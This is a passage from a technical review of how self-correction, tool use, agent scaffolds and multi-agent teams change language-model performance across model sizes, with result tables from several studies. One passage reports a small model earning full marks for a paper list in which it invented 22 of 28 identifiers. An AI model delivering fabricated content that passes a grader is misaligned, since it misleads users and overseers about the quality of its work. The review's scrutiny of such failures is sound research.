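| Wrong answers recognised (d) | 30% | 50% |
| Recognised errors repaired (r) | 20% | 40% |
| Right answers suspected (f) | 20% | 5% |
| Suspected right answers spoiled (b) | 50% | 40% |
| Change from self-correction (points) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Change if a perfect signal marks the wrong answers (points) | +12 | +4 |

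The strong model is better at every step but still gains almost nothing, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. A perfect outside signal flags every wrong answer (d = 1) and no right ones (f = 0), so the gain becomes (1 − a) × r. The weak model then gains more percentage points, although the strong model fixes a larger share of its errors.

In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models criticise and rewrite their own drafts for up to four rounds. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, a gain of about three questions out of 1,319. The models could rarely tell that an answer was wrong. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

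Self-correction worked much better when the model could easily check its draft. In one task, a model had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. Scores rose by 9 points for GPT-3.5, 23 for ChatGPT and 30 for GPT-4, so self-correction helped the more capable models more on this task, although GPT-4 also had the lowest first score. The paper's large gains on dialogue are weaker evidence about scale, because judges chose only between a draft and the same model's revision of it.

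*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. When the researchers asked the models to improve their answers without saying what was wrong, pass rates after five turns were between 2.5 points lower and 2.6 points higher than at the start. Size made little difference. The Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all lost less than half a point.

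In DeepSeek-R1's first revision, 1.4% of results went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the exceptions to the general failure, gaining 7.8 points on law.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) obtained larger gains in mathematics by combining self-correction with voting. A model writes eight solutions, then continues, criticises and corrects each one over four rounds, and the method selects the most common final answer. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 29.4% with an ordinary vote and 58.0% with this method. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics rose from 79.0% to 81.6%. The weaker model gained more in points, in log-odds and in the share of errors removed. But the method runs the model 104 times per problem, compared with 8 for the vote, and Bilal and colleagues did not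 test a vote with the same number of runs.

They also ran the method without the criticism, so that the model corrected its solutions directly.

| Test | 1.5 billion: without → with criticism | 7 billion: without → with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% → 6.7% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% → 6.7% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| AMC | 27.5% → 32.5% | 65.0% → 67.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 23.0% → 24.5% | 44.9% → 47.2% |
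| MATH-500 | 55.6% → 58.0% | 80.4% → 81.6% |

Criticism helped the weaker model more on four of the five tests, but its gain was larger by only one problem on each of the two AIME tests and AMC, and by six problems out of 500 on MATH-500. The two models were also trained differently, so this is only slight evidence that criticism can substitute for scale. The weaker model reached 55.6% on MATH-500 without any criticism, so most of its improvement came from repeatedly rewriting its solutions.

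### When an outside signal finds the error

When an external signal identifies a model's errors, the gain from self-correction depends only on how many errors the model makes and how well it repairs them. Madaan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by letting models revise only their wrong answers. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 0.9. The weakest model gained the most points, so by that measure the signal substituted for capability. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each removed about 13% of their errors, so they were about equally good at repair. The signal came from an answer key, which a real user would not have, though a good software test can serve the same purpose in programming.

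A model may also be too weak to use correct feedback. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, often could not write feedback in the required format. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the feedback, the model tended to repeat its answer or invent a conversation. They suspect that its training on chat data partly caused this. They also did not adapt the prompts to the model.

Lee and colleagues measured the same ability in models of different sizes. After every turn, they told the model which criteria its answer had failed to meet. The table shows pass rates on the first answer and after five turns. The second group consists of Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

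| Model | First answer | After five turns | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 1.4% | 30.1% | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 4.7% | 69.7% | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 6.1% | 64.9% | 58.8 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 0.5% | 22.7% | 22.2 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 2.7% | 44.8% | 42.1 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 5.8% | 53.2% | 47.4 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 6.2% | 57.6% | 51.4 |
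| Distilled, 70 billion | 6.5% | 59.3% | 52.8 |

Detailed feedback adds more percentage points for larger distilled models, while in Llama-3.1 the gain peaks at 70 billion parameters. The smallest distilled model gained the most in log-odds, but that figure is very uncertain because the model had passed only about five problems at the start. Even with feedback on exactly what is missing, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still fails over three-quarters of the problems, which suggests that repair is a serious obstacle for small models.

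Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without marking the criteria each had missed. After five turns, Llama-3.1-70B passed 48.2% of the problems, compared with 4.6% without a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8%, compared with 31.3%. The gains of 43.6 and 44.5 points were almost equal, though Llama gained more in log-odds and Gemini removed a larger share of its failures.

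Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often repair an answer but can't identify what needs repairing. That is probably right, but the experiment exaggerates the difference between these abilities. Most of the checklists were derived from reference answers, so a criterion could reveal part of the solution as well as point to a gap. When models received only half of the criteria, they fixed what those criteria covered and made little progress on the rest.

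### Tools that supply what a model lacks

A tool helps if the model needs what the tool returns, calls it, operates it correctly and uses the result. Stronger models usually need tools less but use them better, so the gain from tools can rise or fall with scale.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to use tools, so their method was not an enhancement in the narrow sense. A model inserted tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, then trained the model on that text. They compared four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J.

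Tools began to help at about 775 million parameters. Smaller models scored about the same with and without them, except when they used a Wikipedia search, which Schick and colleagues think was easier to use. Above that size, models got better both at the tasks themselves and at using the tools, so the gain remained large even in GPT-J.

How well a tool made up for a model's smaller size depended on what the tool did. With a calculator, GPT-J's score on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 14.8% to 40.4%. GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many parameters, scored 14.0% without one. The calculator did the arithmetic, which both models were bad at. Wikipedia search raised GPT-J's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, only from 46.7% to 48.8%, well below GPT-3's 65.9%. The search often returned poor matches, and GPT-J could not reword its query and try again.

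Some information, such as today's date, is unavailable to a model of any size without a tool. On questions that depend on the date, GPT-3 scored 0.8%, while GPT-J's score rose from 5.9% to 27.3% with tools, entirely because of a calendar. Training a larger model does not remove the need for such a tool, so the gain is likely to grow with scale as long as larger models use it better. A calculator or a search of the user's own files is different, because a stronger model can do more of the work without it.

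### Code-search tools on nine models

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) reports the most careful test of tools across model sizes. Models read a description of a software problem and looked for the functions that needed changing. With the baseline tools, they could search for text, open files and list folders. The full toolset added a search by meaning and two tools for exploring how parts of the code are connected. A run counted as correct if the first ten locations the model submitted covered every function that the real fix changed.

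Bellam fixed the hypotheses and tests in late October 2026, before running any of the 500 test tasks. This is called pre-registration, and it prevents a researcher from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. Bellam formally registered the hypotheses and tests in November, after the main runs but before reading the results. Each score is an average over repeated runs, and the first column shows scores for models that saw only the problem description.

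| Model (parameters) | No access to code | Text search | All tools | Gain from added tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 5.9% | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 7.1% | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 9.2% | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 12.4% | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 16.1% | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |
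| Gemma 4 E2B (5.1 billion) | 3.1% | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion) | 2.7% | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B (12 billion) | 0.4% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 |

The largest model in each family gained the least. For Qwen3, this holds whether the gain is measured in points, log-odds or the share of errors removed, and no model was near a ceiling. The Qwen3 models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger models also used more pre-training compute. The Gemma result is weaker evidence because the largest Gemma model failed to submit an answer in 55% of its runs.

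The tools did not allow a small model to match a much larger one. On 1,250 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with all the tools scored 4.6 points below the 32-billion-parameter model with text search alone. Bellam had decided in advance to call the two comparable only if the data ruled out a deficit of more than 5 points, and the data did not. The deficit also ranged from 0.4 to 7.4 points depending on the wording of the prompt.

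Having more tools might change how a model works even if their output is useless, so Bellam built placebo tools with the same names and output format that returned random functions from the same code. The real tools beat the placebos for eight of the nine models, so the gain came from the information the tools returned. For most models, the placebos made no difference compared with text search alone, but they lowered the scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B by 4.4. Some small models are evidently worse at ignoring irrelevant results.

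Bellam also flagged a model for possible memorisation of the fixes if its score without access to the code was more than half its score with text search. Four Qwen3 models met this criterion, including all three in the planned comparison between small models and the largest.

The flag turned out to be unreliable. On 300 tasks created after the models' release, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 17.7% without access to the code and 18.7% with text search. It could not have memorised those fixes, and Bellam attributes such scores mostly to descriptions that name the function. On these tasks, the tools added 11.4 points for this model and only 0.7 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the trend.

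Another part of the gain comes from formatting. Small Qwen3 models often failed to write a location in a valid form, and the added tools printed names the models could copy. When Bellam avoided this problem by scoring only whether models had found the right files, all nine models still gained. For Qwen3, the gain fell from 15.2 points in the smallest model to 2.4 in the largest.

### Why the largest model gained least

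With text search alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found all the right functions in 27% of runs, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 63%. The added tools raised these figures to 51% and 70%. The larger model gained less because text search had already led it to most of what the added tools could find.

Larger models made much better use of relevant search results. In an experiment added after seeing the main results, Bellam placed the right functions among the results of a search at the start of each run. Compared with a search that returned only irrelevant functions, this raised the score by 6.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 16.4 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 21.4 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Giving every model the information directly therefore helps larger models more, while a tool for finding it helps smaller models more if large models can find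 it anyway.

The balance also depends on the rest of the software. When Bellam replaced the separate search and reading tools with a plain command line, the added tools raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 12.8 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 10.2. The large model had searched less successfully with the command line alone, so the tools had more room to improve its score. Longer reasoning reduced the gain for the 4-billion-parameter model from 10.1 points to 5.2, so the gains from different enhancements do not simply add up.

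### Choosing to use a tool

Bellam's models had tools with informative names. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models would try tools whose purpose was unclear. The task was a long division, which a model could do without tools. It also had access to between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which would return the answer. This table shows how often Qwen3.5 models found the working tool, with and without a prompt stating that there was one.

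| Qwen3.5 parameters | Not told | Told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 29% | 42% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 28% |
| 9 billion | 5% | 24% |
| 27 billion | 2% | 60% |

With the hint, tool use fell and then rose as model size increased. The smallest model could rarely do the division, so it tried the tools. The 9-billion-parameter model called no tool in 80 of 180 runs, often attempting a calculation it could not complete. The largest model was the best at long division but still tried an average of 5.6 tools per run. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute the dip to overconfidence. They base this on call counts and sample runs, and did not vary confidence directly.

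Qwen2.5 models also showed a dip when told that one tool worked, but the pattern did not hold in Qwen3, where the largest models used the tools heavily. Without the hint, the largest models in all three families were among the least likely to find the working tool. This was reasonable for the largest Qwen3.5 model, which solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none by hand, yet it found the tool only 6% of the time. The hint raised this to 85%, so the model could search for a tool but rarely did without the hint.

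Software can also make this choice for the model. When GPT-J made the choice itself, it used Wikipedia search on 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, and scored 19.3%, barely above its 18.9% without tools. Schick and colleagues then changed the software to start a tool call whenever the token that begins one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. GPT-J used a tool on every question, and its score rose to 26.3%.

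## Agent scaffolds compared across models

One small change to the software around GPT-J made it use a tool on every question. An agent scaffold controls many such behaviors, and the same design choices can help one model and harm another.

### One pass through the loop

A minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent does little more at each step than run the shell command in the model's reply and add the output to the message history. The model itself has to keep track of its plan, write the commands that find, read and edit files, and decide when the work is finished.

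A fuller scaffold does some of this work for the model. It may shorten the record of earlier steps or add a reminder of the plan. It provides separate tools for reading, searching and editing, so the model supplies arguments instead of writing a shell command, and it may run several tool calls in one pass. Some scaffolds also block a command that the model keeps repeating, or check that the requested files exist before ending the task. These additions lengthen the instructions and require the model to follow more formats correctly.

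Small formatting mistakes add up over a long loop. If a task takes 40 replies and the scaffold ends the run at the first one it cannot parse, a model that formats 99% of its replies correctly finishes 67% of its runs, and one that formats 95% correctly finishes 13%. If the scaffold allows one retry after each bad reply, and the retry is as likely to be right as the first try, these figures rise to 99.6% and 90%. The weaker model gains 78 points and the stronger one 33. Real models often repeat their mistakes, so a retry usually helps less than this.

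A fuller scaffold can also do harm, so its gain has the same form as the gain from self-correction. If a model solves a share u of tasks in the minimal scaffold, and the fuller one rescues a share h of its failures and spoils a share b of its successes, the gain is

(1 − u) × h − u × b

The figures in this table are invented.

| Solved in minimal scaffold (u) | Failures rescued (h) | Successes spoiled (b) | Gain (points) |
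|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 40% | −0.1 |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | +4.0 |
| 45% | 30% | 10% | +12.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 5% | +5.5 |
| 95% | 30% | 2% | −0.4 |

The fuller scaffold helps mid-strength models most, because the weakest model cannot operate it and the strongest has few failures left to fix. On harder tasks, every model solves fewer problems with the minimal scaffold, and the largest gain shifts towards stronger models.

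### Repairing software and building whole programs

Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with thinking mode switched off. The models differ in release date and training method as well as capability, so the study does not isolate the effect of training compute.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent repairs a reported fault in existing software, OpenCode's lead shrank as the Qwen models improved. It fell from about 6 points (roughly 18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. Chance could explain a change of this size. Even if the two scaffolds had different results on only 30 tasks, each lead would be uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, and the difference between the leads by about 5. The lead narrowed gradually across the family, which is somewhat better evidence of a real decline than the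 two end points alone.

Among the five DeepSeek models, the gain from using OpenCode instead of mini-SWE-agent was largest for the models of intermediate strength. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest. With V4-Pro, the strongest, OpenCode solved 34.3% of the tasks and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, a difference of two tasks.

The number of tool calls helps to explain both ends of this curve. R1 made about 8 calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, while V3.2 made 101 in OpenCode. R1 evidently stopped too early to benefit much from the fuller scaffold. V4-Pro made 70 calls in 32 passes in OpenCode, compared with 60 calls in 62 passes in mini-SWE-agent, and read 37% fewer tokens. OpenCode therefore made V4-Pro more efficient but not much more successful.

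Published scores on the older SWE-bench Verified also show a shrinking gain. OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its lead also fell in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25, and the share of errors it removed fell from 29% to 16%. SWE-agent, another scaffold, led mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with the first model and 4.1 with the second. On software repair, then, the fuller scaffolds mostly made up for what weaker models lacked, except when the models were too weak to use them.

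Hu and colleagues found a different pattern on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. The agent can run the original to see what it does, and the new program may need tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. They also ran the strongest model from each family on all 200 tasks and added two more scaffolds, the commercial Claude Code and NanoHarness, which they built by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent.

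| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| NanoHarness | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| OpenCode | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.3% | 52.8% |

Results were similar on GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code to carry out varied practical tasks. OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max, the second-strongest of the five Qwen models, and at V3.1, the third-strongest of the five DeepSeek models. These thresholds are approximate because the test has only 54 tasks, so each one is worth almost 2 points.

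Adding parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time showed that more scaffolding can lower scores. On ProgramBench, tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Subagents with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5. Shortening the record cut the text the models had to read by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details they needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, less than the sum of the separate gains from the file tools and the task-specific subagents.

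The best parts of the scaffold seem to have helped by directing the models' effort. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program 133 times before rebuilding one tool, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, where it had explored too little, it went from 3 runs to 45, and its score rose from 62% to 75%. Better exploration helps only if the model can write the program, which may be why weaker models did not gain from the fuller scaffold. But the researchers tested these parts only on the two strongest models, so they could not show how each part's effect changes with capability.

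### General-assistant questions

Starace's GAIA experiment compared a simple loop with two more structured scaffolds. In the first, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. The same model plays all three roles. In the second, the model writes a full plan without using tools, and then a fresh prompt tells it to execute the plan. The table shows scores on the 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, excluding runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service.

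| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Full plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Moving from the simple loop to the three-role scaffold added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The gain also rose with capability when measured in log-odds or as the share of errors removed, which contradicts the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Outside the Anthropic family, Gemini gained about 6 points and GPT-5.5 about 2. Both had done better than Opus in the simple loop, so capability alone does not determine the gain.

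Opus's 28-point gain depends on how one treats the failed runs. The fault spoiled 43 of its 258 attempts in the three-role scaffold and none in the simple loop. If failed attempts count as wrong, the gain falls to 14 points for Opus, 11 for Haiku and 10 for Sonnet. Leaving them out is fair if the fault struck at random, but it overstates the benefit of the structured scaffolds if the fault struck mainly on hard questions, which may require the model to fetch more web pages. Opus gained the most either way, but its gain could be as little as 3 points larger than Haiku's.

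The unequal tools are a more serious problem. In the simple loop, models operated a web browser, while both structured scaffolds gave them a web search tool and a text editor. Between the two structured scaffolds, which had the same tools, the three-role version beat the full-plan version by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. The choice of scaffold therefore mattered less for the stronger Anthropic models, as Starace had originally predicted. Much of Opus's 28-point gain may have come from better tools rather than from planning or reviewing.

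A scaffold's structure can affect a strong model's score even when the tools stay the same. Gemini scored 11 points higher when it wrote a full plan first than it did in the three-role scaffold, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A scaffold that suits one strong model may therefore keep another from performing as well as it could.

Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length but left reasoning off to control costs. A model that reasons before acting may make its own plan, so a separate planning step would probably add less. In Bellam's experiment, longer reasoning roughly halved the gain from code-search tools for a 4-billion-parameter model. The GAIA results may therefore overstate what these scaffolds add to models in ordinary use.

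### Small models, formats and repetition

Small models often fail before a task properly tests their reasoning. Wang and Huang gave their models 18 tasks that each required producing one or more files, such as a cleaned dataset or a report, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1. Mingbird is the researchers' own scaffold, and pi is a minimal one with four tools.

| Scaffold | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
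|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The smallest model in Mingbird scored about as well as the 4.7-billion-parameter model in OpenCode. This suggests that a scaffold can make up for a sixfold difference in size on such tasks, but the small model's score was unstable. Two more sets of runs with the same setup gave 0.50 and 0.43.

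The low scores in mini-SWE-agent came largely from runs that the scaffold ended because of badly formatted replies. It ended 16 of the 4.7-billion-parameter model's 18 runs for this reason, although that model scored 0.97 in Mingbird. A score of 0.15 therefore reflects a poor fit between the model and the scaffold, and is weak evidence about whether the model can do the work.

Repetition was another common failure. In pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder with a badly written command, got an error, and sent the same command 273 times until the record filled its context window, the most text the model can take in. The same model scored 0.79 on that task in Mingbird, which blocked the repeated command and cleared part of the record. When Wang and Huang switched off one rule against repetition, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. On eight of the 18 tasks, it produced files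 only with the rule on. Mingbird's main design feature, the checks it makes before accepting a job as finished, had no clear effect on the score at any model size.

A scaffold can get a small model to deliver a file whose contents are wrong. Two reviewers examined 60 of the runs without knowing which scaffold had produced them. Both judged the content wrong in eight of the 34 runs with a perfect score. The smallest model received full marks for one list of research papers in which it had invented 22 of the 28 identifiers. The gains in the table are therefore mostly in completing the task in the required form.

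In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) separated format from content more directly. Cho tested three models, listed in the paper at 2 to 3 billion parameters, under three conditions. These were a plain prompt, the same prompt with labels marking the task and where the output goes, and a full pipeline that planned, carried out, checked and, if necessary, repeated the work. The table shows how many of 21 tasks each model completed fully.

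| Model | Plain prompt | Labels added | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 17 | 16 |

With a plain prompt, Llama produced at least partly acceptable work on 20 of the tasks but broke the required format on seven. Formatting was its main weakness, and a little structure seems to have fixed much of the problem, although Cho ran Llama's scaffolded tests in a separate session under different conditions. Gemma gained mainly because the pipeline retried three tasks that had timed out, so much of its improvement came from extra inference compute.

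Qwen could have gained at most one task, but it lost two. A small model can therefore also reach saturation if the tasks are easy enough for it. When the pipeline checked Qwen's work on tasks that required evidence from documents, the model kept producing answers with incomplete citations. Cho suggests, but did not test, that the labels hurt Gemma and Qwen by making the prompts harder to process. The losses could also be due to chance, since each task was run only once and the differences were one or two tasks.

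Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared models over a much wider range of sizes in *Blind Spots*. They gave three models 100 tasks at a computer's command line, such as configuring a system or processing data. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. The scores are averages over three runs.

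| Scaffold | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.0% | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| vanillux2agent | 43.1% | 55.1% | 79.7% |
| Terminus-2 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 84.2% |
| OpenHands | 25.0% | 49.5% | 72.8% |

Compared with mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands lowered the score by 18 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 8 for Tmax-9B and 3 for GLM-5.2. Terminus-2, which makes the model send keystrokes to a live terminal, lowered both small models' scores but raised GLM-5.2's by 8 points. The fuller scaffolds suited the more capable model better here, mainly because they hurt the weaker models more. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with the complicated formats, but the study did not vary the formats separately.

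The two small models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain why OpenHands harmed one much more than the other. Further training evidently helped Tmax-9B work better in OpenHands. Tmax-9B did best in mini-SWE-agent and in vanillux2agent, which the model's developers built from mini-SWE-agent's prompts, so it may also have learned behavior that suits those two scaffolds.

Even when the format causes no trouble, small models can be worse at recognizing a successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues asked the models to pick a successful attempt from the 32 that Qwen3.5-9B made at each task. At least one attempt succeeded on 85% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 picked a successful one on 65%, and Qwen3.5-9B on 54%. A scaffold that relies on the model to check its own work is therefore likely to help small models less.

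### Failures that a scaffold can fix

A scaffold can still remove many of a capable model's errors. On the harder GAIA questions in Starace's experiment, writing a full plan first removed 54% of the errors Gemini made in the simple loop and 25% of those GPT-5.5 made. The tools also changed, which may explain part of the reduction.

The share of tasks a model fails poorly predicts how much a scaffold can improve its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed two-thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in mini-SWE-agent, but OpenCode raised its score by only 0.6 points. On ProgramBench, the model started higher, at 45%, and gained 7.3 points. ProgramBench gives credit for each test a program passes, which makes small improvements easier to see, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Most of the model's remaining failures on SWE-bench Pro must have had causes that OpenCode could not remove.

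Hu and colleagues suggest that software repair has received so much attention that developers may now train models specifically for it. A model could then learn to do what its scaffold once did, much as developers moved chain-of-thought from the prompt into training. If so, fuller scaffolds help most on tasks that models have only recently become able to attempt and have had little training on. The gain on a given kind of task would fade as developers trained models for it, even if they used no more training compute overall.

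## Teams of agents

Hu and colleagues turned their scaffold into a small team when they added subagents. A team keeps each agent's history short, can work on several parts of a task at once, and lets one agent check another's work. But messages between agents use tokens and leave out much of the sender's context, and an agent that receives a mistake may build on it.

The balance of these benefits and drawbacks depends partly on the team's design. In a team with a central coordinator, one agent assigns parts of the task, reads the results and combines them, which gives it a chance to catch mistakes. Independent agents work without contact, and a final step merges their outputs. If that step is a vote, the team is a form of repeated sampling.

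*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with both of these designs and with two others, in which agents also exchange messages directly. In its version of the independent design, the final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

### When dividing the work pays

The study covered 260 configurations, each combining a model, a design and one of six benchmarks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and differed in general capability, but the study did not isolate training compute. The table shows average scores for three of the five designs.

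| Benchmark | Single agent | Central coordinator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
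| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |

Kim and colleagues report these results as relative changes, from +80.8% for the coordinator on Finance Agent to −70.0% for independent agents on PlanCraft. In percentage points, the gain is 28 and the loss is 40.

Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. The coordinator could send one agent to read regulatory news, another to read company filings and a third to assess a company's operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered less. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

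Teams with a coordinator took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues report holding the total at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for both, so each team turn had only about a quarter as many tokens as a single-agent turn.

The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, and are a poor measure of how many answers were wrong. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent.

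### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from 19 terms, including the model's general capability, the number of tools and the single agent's score. Two of the terms determine the threshold. With each variable measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of a larger team is

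0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)

This is zero when the single agent's score is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

A change from gain to loss appears whether performance is measured in points, log-odds or any other measure, so a real threshold would not depend on the metric, as comparisons of gains usually do. But a single agent can score 45% because its model is weak or because the task is hard. The rule is therefore about a model's strength relative to a task, and it would not by itself show that teams help small models more than large ones.

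The threshold is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it.

The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues say their finding holds after this correction, but the main term that remains significant shows only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher. Another term that remains significant suggests that designs prone to passing on errors do worse as the single agent's score rises, which supports a decline but does not locate a threshold.

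Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four team designs would beat the single agent. But each score came from only 20 tasks and was uncertain by about 20 points either way. Taking the best of four noisy scores also makes a team more likely to appear to win by luck. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

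Single agents averaged between 31% and 35% on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, well below the 45% threshold. Adding a coordinator raised the score by 28 points on Finance Agent, added almost nothing on BrowseComp-Plus, and lowered the score by 7 points on Terminal-Bench. The threshold leaves out whether a task can be divided, which evidently mattered more here than the single agent's score.

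### How a threshold can arise without a real one

One possible cause is a ceiling effect, which makes gains look smaller at high scores even if strong models work together just as well as weaker ones.

Combining benchmarks can also make the gain from using a team appear to shrink as the single-agent score rises, even if the gain within each benchmark doesn't depend on the model's strength. Finance Agent has a low single-agent score and tasks that divide easily, while PlanCraft has a high score and tasks that don't, so a line drawn through the results from both benchmarks slopes downwards.

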